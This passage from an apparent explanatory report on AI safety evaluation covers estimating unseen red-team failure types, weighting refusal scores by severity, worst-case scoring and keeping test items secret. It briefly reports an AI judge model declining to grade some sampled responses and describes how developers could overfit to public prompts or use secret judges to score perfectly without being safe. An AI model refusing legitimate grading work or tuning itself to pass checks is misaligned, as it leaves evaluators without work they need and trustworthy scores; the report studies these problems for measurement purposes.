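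Categories that earlier benchmarks neglected can serve as holdouts, since developers have had less reason to train on them. Zeng and colleagues found that 21 of AIR's 45 mid-level categories appeared in at most one of the three earlier benchmarks they examined. One of these, automated decision-making, appeared in none and was among the three categories that models refused least. This fits the idea that developers improve what benchmarks measure. But many people would find it acceptable for a model to assess a loan application, so the low refusal rate may reflect a different view of the harm.

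### Estimating the kinds of failure still unseen

Evaluators sometimes already have a set of failures and want to know how many kinds they have missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in a forest. The statistician I. J. Good published a standard answer in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it grew out of codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

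The Good–Turing estimate uses the types that have appeared exactly once. If a sample contains n failures, and f₁ of them are of a type seen only once, then

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, records 400 failures and sorts them by type. If 20 of the failures are each the only one of their type, about 20 / 400 = 5 percent of further failures should be of types the team hasn't seen. Types seen once are only just common enough to have turned up, so a large number of them suggests that many similarly rare types have not turned up yet.

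The estimate has a margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee that holds for any mix of common and rare types. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 400 failures and 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is about 26 percentage points, which allows anything from 0 to 31 percent. The team would need more than 10,000 failures to reduce the margin to five points. The typical error is much smaller. If another ten types appeared exactly twice, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, or a range of roughly 2 to 8 percent.

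A related formula estimates the total number of types as k × n / (n − f₁), where k is the number of types seen so far. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies it to the different meanings in a language model's answers. A red team with 60 types among its 400 failures would estimate 60 × 400 / 380, or about 63. The true number could be far higher if the unseen types are much rarer than the others.

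Red teams that attack language models don't seem to use Good–Turing routinely. The closest established use is in software testing, where *fuzzers* feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for species, where a species might be a particular path through the program's code. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds a result for tests that find no errors. If no species seen so far involves an error, the first error will belong to a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper bound on the chance of an error. If a fuzzer has tried 10,000 inputs and seen five species once each, that bound is about 0.05 percent.

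The method is hard to apply to red teaming because it assumes random, independent sampling. People who find a weakness usually explore it further, which turns one-off failures into repeated ones and makes the search look more complete than it is. A team that moves on after each failure it finds has the opposite problem, because each kind of failure then appears only once and the estimate is 100 percent. Attacks that a program assembles at random suit the method better, but the estimate then covers only the failures those attacks can find.

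The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its failures. If it merged the 60 types into 12 broad ones, every type might appear more than once, and the estimate would then be zero. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the unseen 5 percent could be new ways to get rude jokes or to get help with a nerve agent.

### Combining the strata into a score

People who compare models usually want a single number, and the way it is calculated can determine which model ranks first. In this example, which uses invented models, the severity-weighted average gives harassment and fraud 5 percent of the weight each, cyberattacks 20 percent and biological weapons 70 percent.

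| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment refused | 99% | 60% | 90% |
| Fraud refused | 97% | 80% | 88% |
| Cyberattacks refused | 98% | 91% | 87% |
| Biological weapons refused | 80% | 99% | 87% |
| Simple average | **93.5%** | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Severity-weighted average | 85.4% | **94.5%** | 87.2% |
| Worst stratum | 80% | 60% | **87%** |

Each model ranks first on one of the three measures, although all three use the same results. Model A suits a company worried about everyday abuse, and model B suits someone worried mainly about pandemics. Model C is the best choice for someone who expects attackers to find the weakest area and considers all four areas equally serious.

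Severity weights are hard to justify. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give principled reasons for the levels. They recommend building on established scales, as security researchers do when they rate software flaws and doctors do when they rate injuries.

Money can sometimes serve as the scale. As an illustration, Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 Turbo's copyright failures would cost a medium-sized platform roughly $14,000 a year in legal costs. They multiplied a 0.6 percent failure rate on HarmBench by the share of relevant queries (about 1 percent), the chance of a lawsuit (0.2 percent), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. Court records and traffic data can supply rough values for these factors, but no comparable records exist for AI-assisted pandemics, so those weights have to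 come from expert judgment.

When experts disagree about the weights, it may be more useful to report the weight at which the ranking changes. In the table, model B ranks first whenever biological weapons get more than about 42 percent of the weight, provided the other three strata keep their relative weights. Two people who would give biological weapons 60 and 95 percent can therefore agree that model B is best.

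Whether to weight by use depends on whether the score should describe a model or its effect on the world. In a test of mental health advice for American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below their standard 12.5 percent of the time in scenarios involving suicide attempts. But they estimated that GPT's total burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large as Claude's, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate could help a regulator set priorities, but it would be a poor reason for a parent to prefer one model over the other.

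A worst-stratum score needs no weights, but it is sensitive to noise. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 90 percent in each of 20 strata, with 50 items per stratum. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be around 82 percent by chance. A test with more strata will therefore tend to produce a lower worst score for the same model, unless each stratum has enough items.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch between two of these approaches. Its index sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into the EU code's four risks. Each item appears in four reworded versions and in a simulated task for an AI agent. The average view uses every result, while the worst-case view averages only the lowest score for each item.

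Across 18 models, worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower, and the models' ranking sometimes changed. Taking the lowest of several noisy results would lower the scores somewhat even if the wording made no difference. A human rater judged that only 83 percent of a sample of the rewritten items still tested the original harm, so some of the drop may come from items that no longer did.

Scores by risk category are informative even without the worst-case view. OpenAI's models lead xAI's overall, 67.5 to 59.6, but trail them on cyber offense, 67.9 to 71.2.

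Emmerson and colleagues also let users take account of how capable a model is, since a weak model's answers are less dangerous. If s is the safety score, c is a capability score out of 100 and w is the weight on capability, then

combined score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

When w is 0, a strong model with s = 80 and c = 60 scores higher than a weak one with s = 50 and c = 20. When w is 0.5, the weak model scores higher, 63 to 57. This is a reasonable way to include a model's potential for uplift, but a general capability score may be a poor measure of whether the model can help with a particular weapon.

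Showing the results for each stratum doesn't guarantee that readers will interpret them correctly. In a small survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what its scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

### Secret items, renewal and cost

Developers can train on a public list, either deliberately or by scraping it with the rest of the web. For this reason, Emmerson and colleagues exclude the original wording of each item from their final scores. MLCommons keeps its official prompts confidential and has written reserve prompts to rotate in. It also keeps its automated judges secret, because a developer could use them as a filter and get a perfect score even if its system isn't perfectly safe.

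AILuminate makes overfitting measurable because its practice set, which developers can request, and its secret official set are random draws from the same pool. If a model has a true refusal rate of 90 percent in a category, its scores on the two sets of 1,000 prompts should rarely differ by more than about three points. A much higher practice score suggests that the developer tuned the model to the practice prompts. The comparison can't detect whether a developer trained well on all 12 published categories and nothing else. Hidden strata are meant to detect this narrower training.

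Secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder. MLCommons publishes 10 percent of its practice set so that people can see what the test is like. Even a sample may be risky in catastrophic domains, because a good list of dangerous questions shows readers what experts consider important. SecureBio therefore restricts access to BioTIER, so outsiders have to trust its specialists to assign prompts to the right tiers. Grading is also difficult, because the answers can be more dangerous than the questions and automated judges may refuse to score them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to score 12 of the responses that Emmerson and colleagues sampled to check their judges.

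Expert time is probably the tightest constraint. BioTIER needed 15 specialists for 542 prompts. If a model fails on none of the 300 prompts in a stratum, that rules out a 1 percent failure rate there. Covering 50 strata this way would take 15,000 prompts, almost 28 times as many as BioTIER has. MLCommons reached 24,000 by paying suppliers, but it checked realism by having 15 volunteers read 30 to 50 prompts each. That may be adequate for insults and fraud, where most people can recognize a realistic request, but it wouldn't be for virology. A sensible compromise is to spend the specialists' time on the few catastrophic strata and let suppliers or language models write most of the rest.

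Renewing the test items makes scores harder to compare over time. If a company's old model scored 90 percent on last year's test and its new model scores 85 percent on this year's, the new model may be worse or the new test may be harder. Running the old model on the new test would show which. If it scores 82 percent, the new model is better. But companies withdraw old models and change the filters around current ones, so the evaluator can't always do this.

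Educational testers handle the problem by keeping some items, called anchors, in both versions and using them to adjust the scores. Anchors work only while they stay secret, and each use gives a developer another chance to log them. Deniz and colleagues propose measuring instead how similarly separate runs of their generator rank the same models. This can show that the rankings are stable, but not that refusal rates are comparable between runs, so a developer who needs to know whether a model's refusal rate has fallen still needs some fixed items. Yu and colleagues also recommend recording the exact version of the judge, its instructions and the model's settings, because changing any of these can alter a score even when the items are identical.
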